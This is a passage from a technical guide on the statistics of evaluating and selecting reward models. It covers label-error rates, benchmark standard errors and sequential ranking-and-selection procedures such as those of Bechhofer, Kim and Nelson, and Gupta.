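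Estimates of the error rate in human labels vary widely. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels in two public datasets and found that the model disagreed with 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a set of chatbot conversations, and 20% in TL;DR, a set of summaries. These figures include the reward model's own mistakes. However, reversing the disputed labels improved the language models then trained on the data, which suggests that many of the labels were wrong.

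*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) gives a much lower count of errors for the HH-RLHF test set. A strong language model confirmed 191 among 8,535 pairs (2.2%), and 118 remained when a majority of three such models had to agree. Removing the 191 pairs raised one model's measured accuracy from 68.5% to 69.2%. The count covers only confirmed errors, so the true number is probably higher.

Some disagreements between labellers disappear when an evaluator turns their ratings into preference pairs. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language models judged whether legal answers were faithful to their sources. Any two of them agreed 84.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% expected by chance. This gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.38, meaning the judges achieved only 38% of the possible improvement over chance. Yet when the team rebuilt its preference pairs from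 the other judges' ratings, 91.7% kept their direction and only 1.2% reversed.

### Systematic label errors

Label errors do more damage when they favour particular candidates. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for label errors by running 114 models on seven benchmarks. They estimated each model's general ability, then checked how agreement with each label changed with ability. Stronger models agree more often with a correct label and less often with a wrong one, so a curve that falls with ability fits the results for a mislabelled item better than one that rises.

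The method flagged 874 of about 19,000 items. A strong language model, after reading arguments for both sides, classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or as a matter of taste. In one of them, the answer labelled as better claims that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan. Some errors came from mechanical labelling rules, such as checking an answer's format but not its quality. Benchmark builders had copied other errors from older datasets.

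In RewardBench 2, the flagged share was 21% for precise instruction following, 10% for factuality, 10% for focus, 9% for mathematics and 7% for safety. These shares show where to look for errors, but they are not exact error rates, because a hard item on which strong models choose the same plausible wrong answer produces the same pattern.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports contrary evidence about the original RewardBench. Three doctoral students each judged 50 of the items that the paper's ten best reward models missed most, where wrong labels should be common. Their majority verdict matched the benchmark's label in 98% of cases. Fifty items is a small sample, but the result leaves open the possibility that the language models used to detect label errors share some errors of their own.

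Most reward models that Land and Bikel tested agreed with the flagged labels about as rarely as other models did. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was the exception, agreeing with 78% of them on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. It may have seen the benchmark data during training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because its training data are not public.

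The same percentages can reverse the order of A and C. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong, and C agrees with 78% of the wrong labels while A agrees with 38%. On those items, C gains 5% × (78% − 38%), or 2 points, relative to A. With correct labels, C would have lost 2 points to A on the same items, so the errors shift the comparison by 4 points and turn A's 2-point lead into a 2-point deficit. Testing 100,000 items instead of 1,000 would only make the developer more confident in the wrong candidate.

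### The error of a RewardBench 2 total

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is also the top model in the results that Malik and colleagues published for RewardBench 2. It scored 84.1, which is 2.0 points more than the runner-up, a judge called LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b. The total is the plain average of six domain scores, so its variance is the sum of the six domain variances divided by 36:

standard error = (1/6) × √(sum over domains of p(1 − p) / n)

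| Domain | Items | Top model | Runner-up | Share of the top model's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | 87.2 | 6% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 33% |
| Mathematics | 183 | 77.6 | 72.7 | 23% |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | 91.3 | 2% |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 1% |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | 90.1 | 35% |

For the top model, this gives a standard error of about 1.1 points. The two smallest domains, ties and precise instruction following, hold 14% of the items but account for about two thirds of the variance. If every item counted equally, the standard error would be about 0.7 points. The calculation treats the ties score as a plain accuracy, although that score also depends on the gaps between the reward model's scores. This approximation probably overstates the standard error, because the formula for right-or-wrong items tends to overstate the error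 of fractional scores, as Miller notes.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) describes the same effect in general benchmarks. In an equal-weight average of two tests, the mathematics test GSM8K supplied 8.6% of the items but about 91% of the variance. Yang and Chen also found that only three of 394 gaps between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard were larger than chance could readily explain.

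The top model's 2.0-point lead on RewardBench 2 could be due to chance. If the two models' errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 1.5 points, and the lead would be 1.4 standard errors. Both models were scored on the same items, so the paired standard error is probably smaller. Wang's rule of thumb gives about 1.1 points, which would put the lead just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Calculating the exact figure requires item-by-item results.

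Precise instruction following accounts for the top model's whole lead of 2.0 points, and the differences in the other five domains roughly cancel out. The top model passed about 106 of the 160 items in that domain and the runner-up about 87. The lead therefore depends on about 19 items in the domain with the most suspect labels, and the top model agrees with such labels unusually often.

### Items that share a prompt

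The formulas so far assume independent items. A developer who has the policy write several answers to each prompt and then pairs them up gets related items, because a candidate that misjudges a topic will probably get several of its pairs wrong. With m items per prompt and a correlation of ρ between the results on items from the same prompt, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose the developer's 1,000 items come from 250 prompts with four items each, and the correlation between items from the same prompt is 0.2. The variance is then 60% higher than with independent items, so the 1,000 items give the same precision as 625 independent ones. The standard error of the difference between A and C rises from 1.22 to 1.55 points.

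Miller gives a general formula, the clustered standard error, which adds up the results within each prompt before measuring how much they vary. The clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and almost twice the ordinary one on a mathematics test with each question translated into several languages.

The right grouping depends on where the developer wants the result to hold. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on 57 school and university subjects. The models had clearly distinct ranks when they treated every result as independent, but several ranks overlapped when they treated the subjects as a sample from a wider range of subjects. A reward model that will score conversations on new topics needs the second calculation, with results grouped by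 topic rather than by prompt.

### Judges and software

A language model used as a judge can change its verdict when asked twice. Wang separates this prediction noise from the noise of drawing the items, and finds that prediction noise is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons. Averaging several verdicts per item reduces it. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across items, and two verdicts per item cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. More verdicts could never cut it by more than two thirds, because the noise from drawing the items remains. Repeating verdicts is worthwhile when labels are expensive and judge runs are cheap. If labelled items are plentiful, it is better to use each run on a new item, which reduces both kinds of noise.

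Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much a language model's output varies. A judge that is right 60% of the time on an item becomes right every time, and one that is right 40% of the time becomes wrong every time. Lowering the temperature can therefore increase the variation between items, and the developer ends up testing a different judge from the one they intend to use.

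When a judge supplies the labels, the choice of judge adds an error that does not shrink with more items. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges rate 141 answers for safety. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements over particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. In this test and one on political opinions, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. These figures overstate the problem for a comparison of candidates, because a judge's strictness changes the differences between candidates' scores only if it affects some candidates' scores more than others.

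Ordinary reward models involve no deliberate randomness, but their scores still depend on the software that runs them. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a strong reward model whose accuracy on 985 prompts was 76.4%, 77.1% or 77.6% with batches of 1, 5 or 20 texts. The batch size changes the padding and rounding, which can reverse the order of two answers with nearly equal scores. A weaker model, run with the wrong conversation format, moved from 43.1% to 47.7%. According to the article, most results of this kind probably have errors of 1 to 3%. Testing on more items averages out some of the rounding errors, but a wrong format or a cut-off text can bias the whole test.

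### Training seeds

Whether seeds count as noise depends on what the developer is choosing. The seed doesn't matter when choosing among finished reward models, because each model's true score is fixed. But if the developer is comparing two training recipes, such as different learning rates or base models, and plans to train again with the winner, they need to know how much of the difference in scores came from chance variation in training.

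In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks and three model sizes, changing only the random seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy was between 0.3 and 1.2 points. The results of Malik and colleagues are consistent with this. In two pairs of reward models with the same listed recipe, the two models' totals differ by about 1 point.

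When scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the difference between single runs of two recipes has a standard deviation of 1 point. This raises the total error from 1.22 to about 1.6 points for two recipes as far apart as A and C, tested on 1,000 items. Even with unlimited items, a recipe that is 1 point worse on average would win about 16% of the time, and only more training runs would reduce that risk.

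Changing the random seed can alter a reward model's choices much more than its accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues found that, on two of the tasks, reward models built on base models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports that when ten reward models were trained under identical conditions, their scores for the same answer typically had a standard deviation of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 20. The gap between the scores of the better and the worse answer varied less. Experiments that use less compute probably understate the effect of seeds. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), for instance, describes an experiment with ten output layers trained on a single frozen base model.

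### What to record for each item

A table of final scores is not enough to calculate paired errors, clustered errors or the number of labels still needed. For every item and candidate, the developer should keep:

- an identifier for the item, its prompt, its topic and its benchmark domain
- the candidate's raw score for each answer, which gives both the verdict and the size of the gap
- every label separately, with the person or judge who gave it and the instructions they followed
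- every repeated verdict, if the candidate is a judge that varies between runs
- the reason for labelling the item, either a disagreement between candidates or a random draw, and the probability of the draw
- the candidate's exact checkpoint, training recipe and seed
- the software version, batch size, numerical precision, conversation format and length limit
- the cost of the label and of the run
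- whether the item has already played a part in choosing a candidate, since only held-out items give an unbiased score for the winner

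## Picking one winner with an indifference-zone guarantee

Suppose the developer wants to name one winner and be wrong at most 5% of the time. Statisticians have studied this problem as "ranking and selection" since the 1950s, first to compare crops and medical treatments and later to compare computer simulations. Their procedures use the standard error of a comparison to calculate how many items to test. The exact wording of each procedure's guarantee matters when several candidates are nearly as good as the best.

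### Why no fixed number of items is enough

Suppose candidate A leads B by 1 point. With a discordance rate of 15%, it takes about 4,100 shared items to cut the chance that B outscores A to 5%. A lead of 0.1 points would take about 410,000 items, and 0.01 points would take about 41 million. The number of items needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, which the developer doesn't know.

A cleverer use of the same items would not help, as *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2021) explains. For any fixed number of items, the chance of picking each candidate changes smoothly as the true scores change. If A and B are exactly tied, their chances of being picked add up to at most 100%, so at least one of them has a chance of 50% or less, well below 95%. Putting that candidate a tiny fraction of a point ahead makes it the best but barely changes its chance, so the procedure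 would often miss it.

A developer can avoid this by not fixing the number of test items in advance. Hong and colleagues describe a 2016 procedure that keeps testing until the gap is clear. It finds a unique best candidate with the required probability, however small that candidate's lead. But nobody can say beforehand how many items it will use, and it may never stop if the top two are tied.

### Bechhofer's procedure

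In 1954 the statistician Robert Bechhofer proposed a weaker guarantee. The experimenter chooses δ, and the procedure has to find the best candidate only if that candidate leads by at least δ:

P(picking the best candidate) ≥ 1 − α, whenever best true score − second-best true score ≥ δ

The procedure itself is simple. Test every candidate on n items and pick the one with the highest measured score, where

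n = (hσ/δ)²

Here σ² is the variance of one item's result, which Bechhofer assumed to be known and equal for all candidates, and h is a constant that depends on α and the number of candidates, k.

*Selecting the Best System* (Kim and Nelson, 2003) gives the proof, which rests on the hardest case the guarantee covers. In this case, called the least favourable configuration, every other candidate is exactly δ below the best. In the running example, A would be at 76% and the other nine at 74%. If any of the nine were worse, A would be more likely to win, so a sample large enough for this case is large enough whenever the best candidate leads by δ or more.

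To find h, measure each candidate's luck in standard errors of a single score, σ/√n, and let h be the size of δ in those units. A wins if no rival's luck beats its own by h or more. The chance of this has to be 1 − α:

∫ Φ(h + t)^(k−1) φ(t) dt = 1 − α

In this equation, t is the sampling error in A's mean score, measured in standard errors, φ(t) is the standard normal density at t, and Φ(h + t) is the chance, given t, that one rival scores below A. The exponent is k − 1 because all k − 1 rivals must score below A. For ten candidates and a 95% guarantee, h is 3.418. Some tables instead list h/√2, for use as the h in n = 2h²σ²/δ².

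For candidates that score 74% to 76%, σ² is about 0.187. With δ = 2 points, each candidate needs about 5,500 items if each is scored on a separate set.

When candidates are scored on shared items, the paired variance of 0.15 replaces 2σ², the variance of the difference between two independent candidates. This means using 0.075 instead of 0.187 for σ², which reduces n to about 2,200. The substitution works because every pair in the example has the same discordance rate, so the nine comparisons with A have the same correlations as they would with independent candidates. In a real pool the rates differ, and the developer can use the largest rate with the Bonferroni bound described below, which adds about 10% for ten candidates.

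Evaluating ten candidates on one shared set of items instead of separate sets reduces the labels needed from 55,000 to 2,200, and the cost from $275,000 to $11,000 at $5 per label. If the developer labels only the items on which the candidates disagree, and these are 40% of the total, the cost falls to about $4,400.

| Candidates | h | Items each, separate sets | Labels in total, separate sets | Items in one shared set |
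|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 2,500 | 5,100 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 3.06 | 4,400 | 22,000 | 1,700 |
| 10 | 3.42 | 5,500 | 55,000 | 2,200 |
| 20 | 3.72 | 6,500 | 130,000 | 2,600 |
| 100 | 4.31 | 8,700 | 870,000 | 3,500 |

Extra candidates add little to the size of a shared set. Going from 10 to 100 takes only about 60% more items. Jacobovic and Zuk (2017) discuss the limit for very large pools in *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Selection Procedures for Independent Gaussian Populations*, where n grows like 2σ² ln(k − 1)/δ². This formula gives far too few items for ten candidates, but its logarithm explains why the increase is so small.

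The choice of δ matters far more. For ten candidates, halving δ from 2 points to 1 quadruples the number of items required, to about 22,000 per candidate with separate sets and 8,800 with a shared one. Doubling δ from 2 points to 4 cuts these to about 1,400 and 540.

### Normal scores and independent items

Bechhofer's formula assumes that measured scores are normally distributed. A single result is 0 or 1, but the average of a few thousand results is very close to normal. A developer who doesn't want to rely on this approximation can use a bound that holds for any scores between 0 and 1. Eckman and Henderson (2018) show in *Guarantees on the Probability of Good Selection* that n = (2/δ²) × ln(2k/α) items per candidate are enough. In the example, this bound requires 30,000 items per candidate instead of 5,500, which is a lot of extra evaluation to avoid a small error.

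Wrong labels and dependence between items do more harm than the normal approximation. With four items per prompt and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the example needs 3,500 shared items instead of 2,200. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, the developer has to replace δ in the formula with 1.6 points. With both problems, the example needs about 5,500 shared items.

A total averaged over domains, such as RewardBench 2's, needs one more adjustment. The developer can group the items into batches with a fixed number from each domain and treat each batch's total as one observation. Batch totals are also closer to normally distributed than results on single items.

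### Rinott's procedure for unknown variances

Bechhofer's procedure needs σ before testing starts. Kim and Nelson note that no procedure with a single round of testing can give his guarantee if the variances are unknown. Yosef Rinott's procedure of 1978 uses two rounds:

1. Test each candidate on n₀ items and calculate the sample variance of its results, S².
2. Calculate the total number of items for that candidate, N = (h_R × S/δ)², rounded up, or n₀ if that is larger.
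3. Test the candidate on the remaining N − n₀ items.
4. Pick the candidate with the highest average over all its items.

A candidate with more variable results gets more items. The constant h_R is larger than Bechhofer's h because S² is only an estimate. Goldsman, Kim and Nelson (2005), in *Statistical Selection of the Best System*, give the integral that defines it:

∫ [ ∫ Φ( h_R / √(ν(1/x + 1/y)) ) f(y) dy ]^(k−1) f(x) dx = 1 − α

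where ν = n₀ − 1 and f is the density of the chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom, which describes the error in the variance estimates. For ten candidates and a very large first round, h_R approaches 3.58. The procedure then takes about 10% more items than Bechhofer's, or 6,000 for each candidate in the example.

A small first round makes the estimates worse and h_R larger. Jacobovic and Zuk compare Rinott's procedure with an earlier one by Dudewicz and Dalal, which gives the items unequal weights in the final average. As the pool grows without limit, Rinott's procedure needs 2^(2/(n₀−1)) times as many items as the earlier one, where n₀ is the number of items in the first round. That is 17% more with a first round of 10 items and 3% more with 50.

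A developer who measures accuracy rarely needs Rinott's procedure. The variance of a 0/1 result can't exceed 0.25, so about 7,300 items per candidate are always enough for the example's δ. If the candidates judge the same pairs of answers, the developer can count how often they disagree before paying for any labels.

The procedure is more useful for results on a wider scale, such as grades from 0 to 10 for the answers each candidate selects in a best-of-N test. It assumes that results are normally distributed and independent across candidates. Hong and colleagues point to variants for candidates tested on the same items, starting with one by Clark and Yang in 1986.

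### Kim and Nelson's procedure

Bechhofer's and Rinott's procedures test every candidate to the end, even one that has fallen far behind. They also use sample sizes large enough for the least favourable configuration, while the candidates in the example are spread over 9 points. Given the candidates' true scores, one could calculate that about 520 shared items give a 95% chance of picking A, B or C.

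The developer doesn't know the true scores but can watch the results come in. Edward Paulson published a procedure in 1964 that tests one item at a time and drops candidates as they fall behind. Seong-Hee Kim and Barry Nelson extended it in 2001 to unknown and unequal variances:

1. Test all candidates on the same n₀ items. For each pair, calculate S², the sample variance of the item-by-item differences.
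2. Calculate h² = (n₀ − 1) × [(2α/(k − 1))^(−2/(n₀−1)) − 1].
3. After n items, calculate a margin for each pair, W = h²S²/(2δn) − δ/2, or zero if that is negative.
4. Drop every candidate whose average is behind that of any surviving candidate by more than the pair's margin.
5. If more than one candidate is left, test the survivors on another item and go back to step 3.

In the running example with n₀ = 200, h² is about 9.2, and the margin after n items is 3,450/n − 1 percentage points. It starts at 16 points and shrinks to 2.5 after 1,000 items and to zero after 3,450. If every measured gap equalled the true one, J would drop out after 345 items, F after 575, D after about 860, C after 1,150 and B after 1,730.

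The run just described saves more on scoring than on items. It uses 1,730 items, about a fifth fewer than Bechhofer's 2,200, and scores only about 8,400 combinations of candidate and item, compared with 22,000. The procedure is therefore most useful when each candidate is expensive to run, as long-reasoning judges are. If the scores are very close, it can take up to 3,450 items, more than Bechhofer's procedure would.

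The guarantee comes from treating each comparison as a random walk. The running total of item-by-item differences between the best candidate and one rival tends to drift upward. The margins form a triangle around zero, wide at first and narrowing to a point. Kim and Nelson chose the triangle's size so that the total exits on the wrong side, eliminating the best candidate, with a probability of at most α/(k − 1), where k is the number of candidates. With nine rivals, the nine risks add up to at most α.

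The proof assumes normally distributed results, but it allows the candidates to share items because S² is the variance of a paired difference. With 0/1 scores, the first round must be large enough that S² is unlikely to be zero. Two candidates with a discordance rate of 15% have a 20% chance of agreeing on all of the first 10 items. S² and the margin would then both be zero, and the next item on which the candidates differed would eliminate one of them. A first round of 200 items makes this practically impossible. The items should also be in random order, because if the benchmark is sorted by domain, a candidate could be eliminated on safety questions before being tested on mathematics.

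### The Bonferroni bound and Frazier's procedure

Adding up the nine risks relies on the Bonferroni inequality, which states that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their chances. The sum overstates the risk when the events tend to happen together, as they do here. If A is unlucky with the items, several rivals may overtake it at once, and the sum counts that single failure several times. To keep the sum below 5%, a procedure has to use more items than it needs.

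In the single-round case, the example would need 2,400 shared items with the Bonferroni bound, rather than 2,200 with the exact integral. With 100 candidates, the Bonferroni bound would require about 17% more items than the exact integral.

Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier (2015), in *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure*, call the Bonferroni bound the second-largest cause of oversampling in sequential procedures. The largest is that real candidates are usually easier to separate than those in the least favourable configuration. Any procedure with an indifference-zone guarantee must allow for that configuration, so removing the Bonferroni bound is the more promising way to use fewer items.

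Peter Frazier did this in 2014 with a procedure that gives each surviving candidate a weight:

weight of candidate i = exp(δR_i/σ²) / (sum of exp(δR_j/σ²) over all surviving candidates j)

R_i is the number of items that candidate i has ranked correctly so far. The weight is the probability that i is the best, assuming that all candidates were equally likely to be the best at the start and that the others are all exactly δ below the best. Each of the ten candidates therefore starts with a weight of 10%.

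After each item, the procedure stops and picks the leader if the leader's weight has reached P, which starts at 1 − α. It drops the weakest candidate if its weight is at most c = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/(k−1)), or about 0.57% in the example. After dropping a candidate with weight q, it divides P by 1 − q and recalculates the weights of the rest. Raising P makes up for the small risk that the dropped candidate was the best.

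With two candidates on separate sets of items, one reaches 95% when it has 28 more correct items than the other. With more candidates, each weight depends on all of them, so there are no pairwise risks to add up. In the least favourable configuration, the chance of picking the best is almost exactly 1 − α. Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier report that the procedure uses far fewer items than Kim and Nelson's, especially in large pools.

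Frazier's original proof assumed normal results with known variances. Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier extended it to other distributions, including 0/1 scores, but only in the limit as δ and the gaps between candidates shrink towards zero. In simulations with 100 options, they made the procedure miss its 90% target by giving the best option 100 times the variance of the others and using too small a first round. The variances of accuracy scores can't differ that much if the candidates are similar, and here σ² ranges only from 0.18 to 0.22 between A and J.

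The need for independent candidates is a more serious limitation. In the running example, the developer could still use shared items with σ² = 0.075, because all pairs have the same discordance rate. If the rates vary, the proof no longer applies, and Kim and Nelson's procedure on shared items is the safer choice. It usually needs fewer labels than Frazier's procedure on separate sets.

*Efficient Fully Sequential Indifference-Zone Procedures Using Properties of Multidimensional Brownian Motion* (Dieker and Kim, 2021) offers another way to avoid the Bonferroni bound. Its procedure used up to 30% fewer observations than Frazier's in hard cases and about as many in easy ones. It also assumes independent candidates, and Dieker and Kim have no proof that it meets its target.

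### When the top candidates are within δ

The example shows a gap in all these guarantees. A leads B by 1 point, less than the δ of 2 points that Bechhofer's guarantee requires, so the guarantee does not even rule out picking J. Real pools are likely to fail this condition too, because adding candidates makes it more likely that two of the best will be close. The developer also cannot check the condition without knowing the true scores.

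A procedure that can find a clear winner may still fail to pick a good candidate when there are several. Eckman and Henderson's *Fixed-Confidence, Fixed-Tolerance Guarantees for Selection-of-the-Best Procedures* (2018) gives an invented example. The procedure picks the candidate with the highest measured score if it is well ahead of the second, and otherwise picks at random from all the candidates except the top two. It meets the indifference-zone guarantee, but it will usually reject the two best candidates when they are close.

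Nobody would use such a procedure, but it shows that the guarantee leaves out something the developer needs. The developer could reduce δ until the condition seems likely to hold. In the example, this means setting δ to 1 point and using 8,800 shared items, most of them to detect a difference the developer doesn't care about.

Eckman and Henderson recommend a different guarantee. The probability of correct selection is the chance of picking the candidate with the highest true score. The probability of good selection is the chance of picking any candidate within δ of it, and the guarantee is

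P(true score of the pick is within δ of the best) ≥ 1 − α, for all true scores

This guarantee has no condition on the gaps, and δ is now what the developer thought it was, a loss small enough to accept. Writers differ on whether a candidate exactly δ below the best counts as good, and in the running example it does. Researchers who study best-arm identification call this a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. *The (Surprising) Sample Optimality of Greedy Procedures for Large-Scale Ranking and Selection* also supports it on the grounds that the single best candidate in a large pool may be prohibitively hard to find, while a good one is usually much easier.

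Bechhofer's procedure already gives this stronger guarantee with the same n. Kim and Nelson's tutorial includes a proof. This works because the sample is large enough that, with 95% probability, no rival gains δ or more on the best candidate through luck. In that case, a rival more than δ below the best can't finish first, whatever the other true scores are. With 2,200 shared items, the developer in the example has about an 88% chance of picking A and an 11% chance of picking B. The chance of picking D or anything below it is less than 0.02%.

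The guarantee is harder to prove for procedures that drop candidates along the way. The simplest proof would show that improving one candidate never makes another more likely to be selected. Eckman and Henderson recount a counterexample by Anthony Hayter with three candidates, in which the procedure keeps the top two after a first round and then tests those two heavily. If the worst candidate improves, it is more likely to push the best one out in the first round, and then the middle one wins. The counterexample rules out this proof, but it doesn't show that the procedure picks bad candidates too often.

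| Procedure | Drops candidates early? | Proof of good selection, as of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Bechhofer | No | Yes |
| Rinott | No | Yes |
| Clark and Yang, for shared items | No | Yes |
| Ma and Henderson | No | Yes |
| Good Selection Procedure (GSP) | Yes | Yes |
| Paulson | Yes | Only with wider margins |
| Kim and Nelson | Yes | No, the published proof is incorrect |
| Frazier | Yes | No |

Two of these were designed for good selection. Ma and Henderson's procedure, from *An Efficient Fully Sequential Selection Procedure Guaranteeing Probably Approximately Correct Selection* (2017), keeps an upper and a lower confidence limit for each candidate and stops when the leader's lower limit is above every other candidate's upper limit minus δ. The Good Selection Procedure, from *Efficient Ranking and Selection in Parallel Computing Environments* (2015), runs rounds of elimination followed by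 a final round like Rinott's, and splits the allowed error between the two stages.

Eckman and Henderson expect that many procedures without a proof of the guarantee still provide it, because they don't behave as strangely as the counterexample. Even so, Bechhofer's procedure is the natural choice for ordinary reward models on shared labelled items, since it has the proof and needs only slightly more labels than its rivals. Kim and Nelson's procedure is worth using despite its weaker assurance when running the candidates is the main expense.

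### Selection with a safety minimum

If the developer chooses only among candidates that reach a minimum safety score, the safety test can mistakenly pass a candidate whose true safety score is below the minimum, or reject the accurate and safe candidate that should have won.

No number of items will settle whether a candidate exactly at the minimum passes, just as no number will separate two tied candidates. The remedy in both cases is a tolerance. If the minimum is 90% and the developer adds a tolerance of 3 points, a candidate with a true safety score of 90% or less should fail, one with 93% or more should pass, and either result is acceptable in between.

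The two errors call for different treatment. Any of the ten candidates might be unsafe and slip through, so the developer has to divide the allowed risk of a false pass by ten. A false rejection matters only if it removes the most accurate of the safe candidates, so that risk needs no division. The overall 5% might be split as follows:

- 1% for passing any unsafe candidate, which is 0.1% for each of the ten
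- 2% for rejecting the most accurate safe candidate
- 2% for a bad choice on accuracy among those that pass

The pass mark must be 3.09 standard errors above 90% to limit the chance of passing a candidate with a true safety score of 90% to 0.1%, and 2.05 standard errors below 93% to limit the chance of failing a candidate at 93% to 2%. About 2,340 safety items and a pass mark of 91.9% meet both conditions. The accuracy comparison needs about 2,900 shared items instead of 2,200 because its allowed error probability is 2% rather than 5%. There is then at least a 95% probability that the winner has a true safety score above 90% and an accuracy within 2 points of the best candidate whose safety is 93% or more.

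Most public benchmarks have too few prompts to reach these numbers. RewardBench 2 has 450 safety prompts, which give a standard error of 1.4 points for a candidate at 90%. A developer who has only those prompts must accept a wider tolerance or higher risks. Labelling only the prompts on which candidates disagree doesn't help, because it measures only the differences between candidates. The developer can save money by checking safety only for the candidates that could still win on accuracy, as long as they keep to the planned pass mark and division of the error.

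### Choosing δ

Developers should set δ according to how much they would lose by picking a worse candidate. Goldsman and colleagues give the example of a warehouse that compares 25 inventory policies and treats them as equivalent if their expected profits differ by less than about $10,000. A reward model's accuracy isn't measured in dollars, so developers have to estimate how much a point of accuracy matters downstream.

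A developer with decent candidates can use a larger δ for reinforcement learning than for best-of-N sampling, because a one-point difference probably matters less. With δ = 5 points, ten candidates need only about 350 shared items, and the money saved can go towards a training run.

Reducing δ from 2 points to 1 takes 6,600 more shared items, which cost $33,000 if every item gets a $5 label. In the running example, the average loss from picking B or C instead of A is about 0.12 points with 2,200 items, and the extra items would reduce it to about 0.01. That reduction would justify the cost only if a point of accuracy were worth at least about $300,000.

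This calculation uses the average loss, while the guarantees limit only how often the loss exceeds δ. A procedure that picks a bad candidate 5% of the time could in principle pick a terrible one in each of those cases. Chick (2003), in *Expected Opportunity Cost Guarantees and Indifference Zone Selection Procedures*, argues that limiting the expected loss itself may make more sense for business decisions. However, the developer would need a limit as strict as 0.1 points for it to ensure, on its own, a 95% chance of picking a candidate within 2 points of the best.

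## Keeping a shortlist that contains the best candidate

With 1,000 labelled items instead of 2,200, the developer cannot pick a winner with the 95% guarantee, but can still rule out J and most of the other weak candidates. In 1956 the statistician Shanti Gupta proposed a rule for choosing a shortlist that contains the best candidate with a chosen probability. The length of the shortlist depends on the data.

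### Gupta's rule

Test all k candidates on n items each, then keep every candidate whose measured score satisfies

measured score ≥ highest measured score − dσ/√n

Gupta and Panchapakesan (1971), in *On Multiple Decision (Subset Selection) Procedures*, define d by the same integral as h in Bechhofer's procedure, so it is 3.418 for ten candidates at 95%. Bechhofer's procedure sets the width dσ/√n equal to δ and solves for n, while Gupta's takes n as given and places the cut-off dσ/√n below the leader. As before, σ² is the variance of one item's result. With 1,000 shared items, σ² is 0.075 and the cut-off is 3.0 points below the leader. With a separate set of 1,000 items for each candidate, σ² is 0.187 and the cut-off is 4.7 points below.

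The rule works because the best candidate drops out only if another candidate outscores it by more than dσ/√n. No other candidate has a higher true score, so the other candidate's error (measured score minus true score) would have to exceed the best candidate's by more than that amount. Bechhofer's integral is the probability that none of the other k − 1 errors exceeds the best candidate's by that much, and the choice of d makes this probability 1 − α.

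The argument does not use δ or require a minimum n, beyond the few hundred items needed to make measured scores roughly normal. The probability that the shortlist contains the best candidate is exactly 1 − α when all candidates are tied and higher otherwise. In the running example, A stays on the shortlist about 99.9% of the time.

The developer gives up control over the length of the shortlist:

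| Shared items | Cut-off below the leader | Average number of survivors out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.2 points | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points | 3.3 |
| 2,200 | 2.0 points | 2.5 |
| 8,800 | 1.0 point | 1.5 |

With 1,000 items in separate sets, about 4.7 candidates stay on the shortlist on average. The shortlist is longest when all candidates have the same true score. Gupta and Panchapakesan show that its average length can then reach k(1 − α), or 9.5 out of ten. More items do not shorten it in that case, because the cut-off and the chance differences between measured scores shrink together.

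*Screening Simulated Systems for Optimization* (Zhao, Eckman and Gatica, 2023) describes an "impossible triangle" of confidence, sample size and shortlist length. A developer can fix any two, but not all three. Bechhofer's procedure fixes the confidence and a shortlist length of one, and these determine the sample size.

In a real pool, discordance rates differ between pairs of candidates, so the developer can compare candidates pair by pair instead. With ten candidates and a Bonferroni correction, a candidate stays on the shortlist if it trails no other by more than 2.54 standard errors of their paired difference. This limit is 3.1 points in the example, or 3.9 points if each prompt has four items with a within-prompt correlation of 0.2.

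### Protecting the best or every good candidate

Gupta's rule protects only A. It may drop B or C, even though both are within δ of A. This matters if the developer plans to choose among the survivors by another criterion, such as running cost, because the rule may already have dropped the cheapest candidate.

Adding δ to the cut-off solves this. With 1,000 shared items, the cut-off becomes 5.0 points and the shortlist grows to about five candidates. Each candidate within 2 points of the best then has at least a 95% chance of staying on the shortlist. Keeping all of these candidates at once with 95% probability requires an even larger cut-off.

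A developer who will run a selection procedure on the shortlist needs it to contain only one good candidate. Zhao and colleagues point out that some procedures for picking a winner produce such a shortlist if the developer stops them early. Ma and Henderson's procedure, for example, has at most a 5% chance of ever eliminating all the good candidates, so the candidates left when the budget runs out have at least a 95% chance of including a good one.

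### Screening first, then selecting

Barry Nelson and three co-authors combined a shortlist with an indifference-zone procedure in *Simple Procedures for Selecting the Best Simulated System* (2001). The first round of testing removes uncompetitive candidates, which spares them the second and usually much larger round. Goldsman and colleagues set out the steps, here with a slightly more cautious screen:

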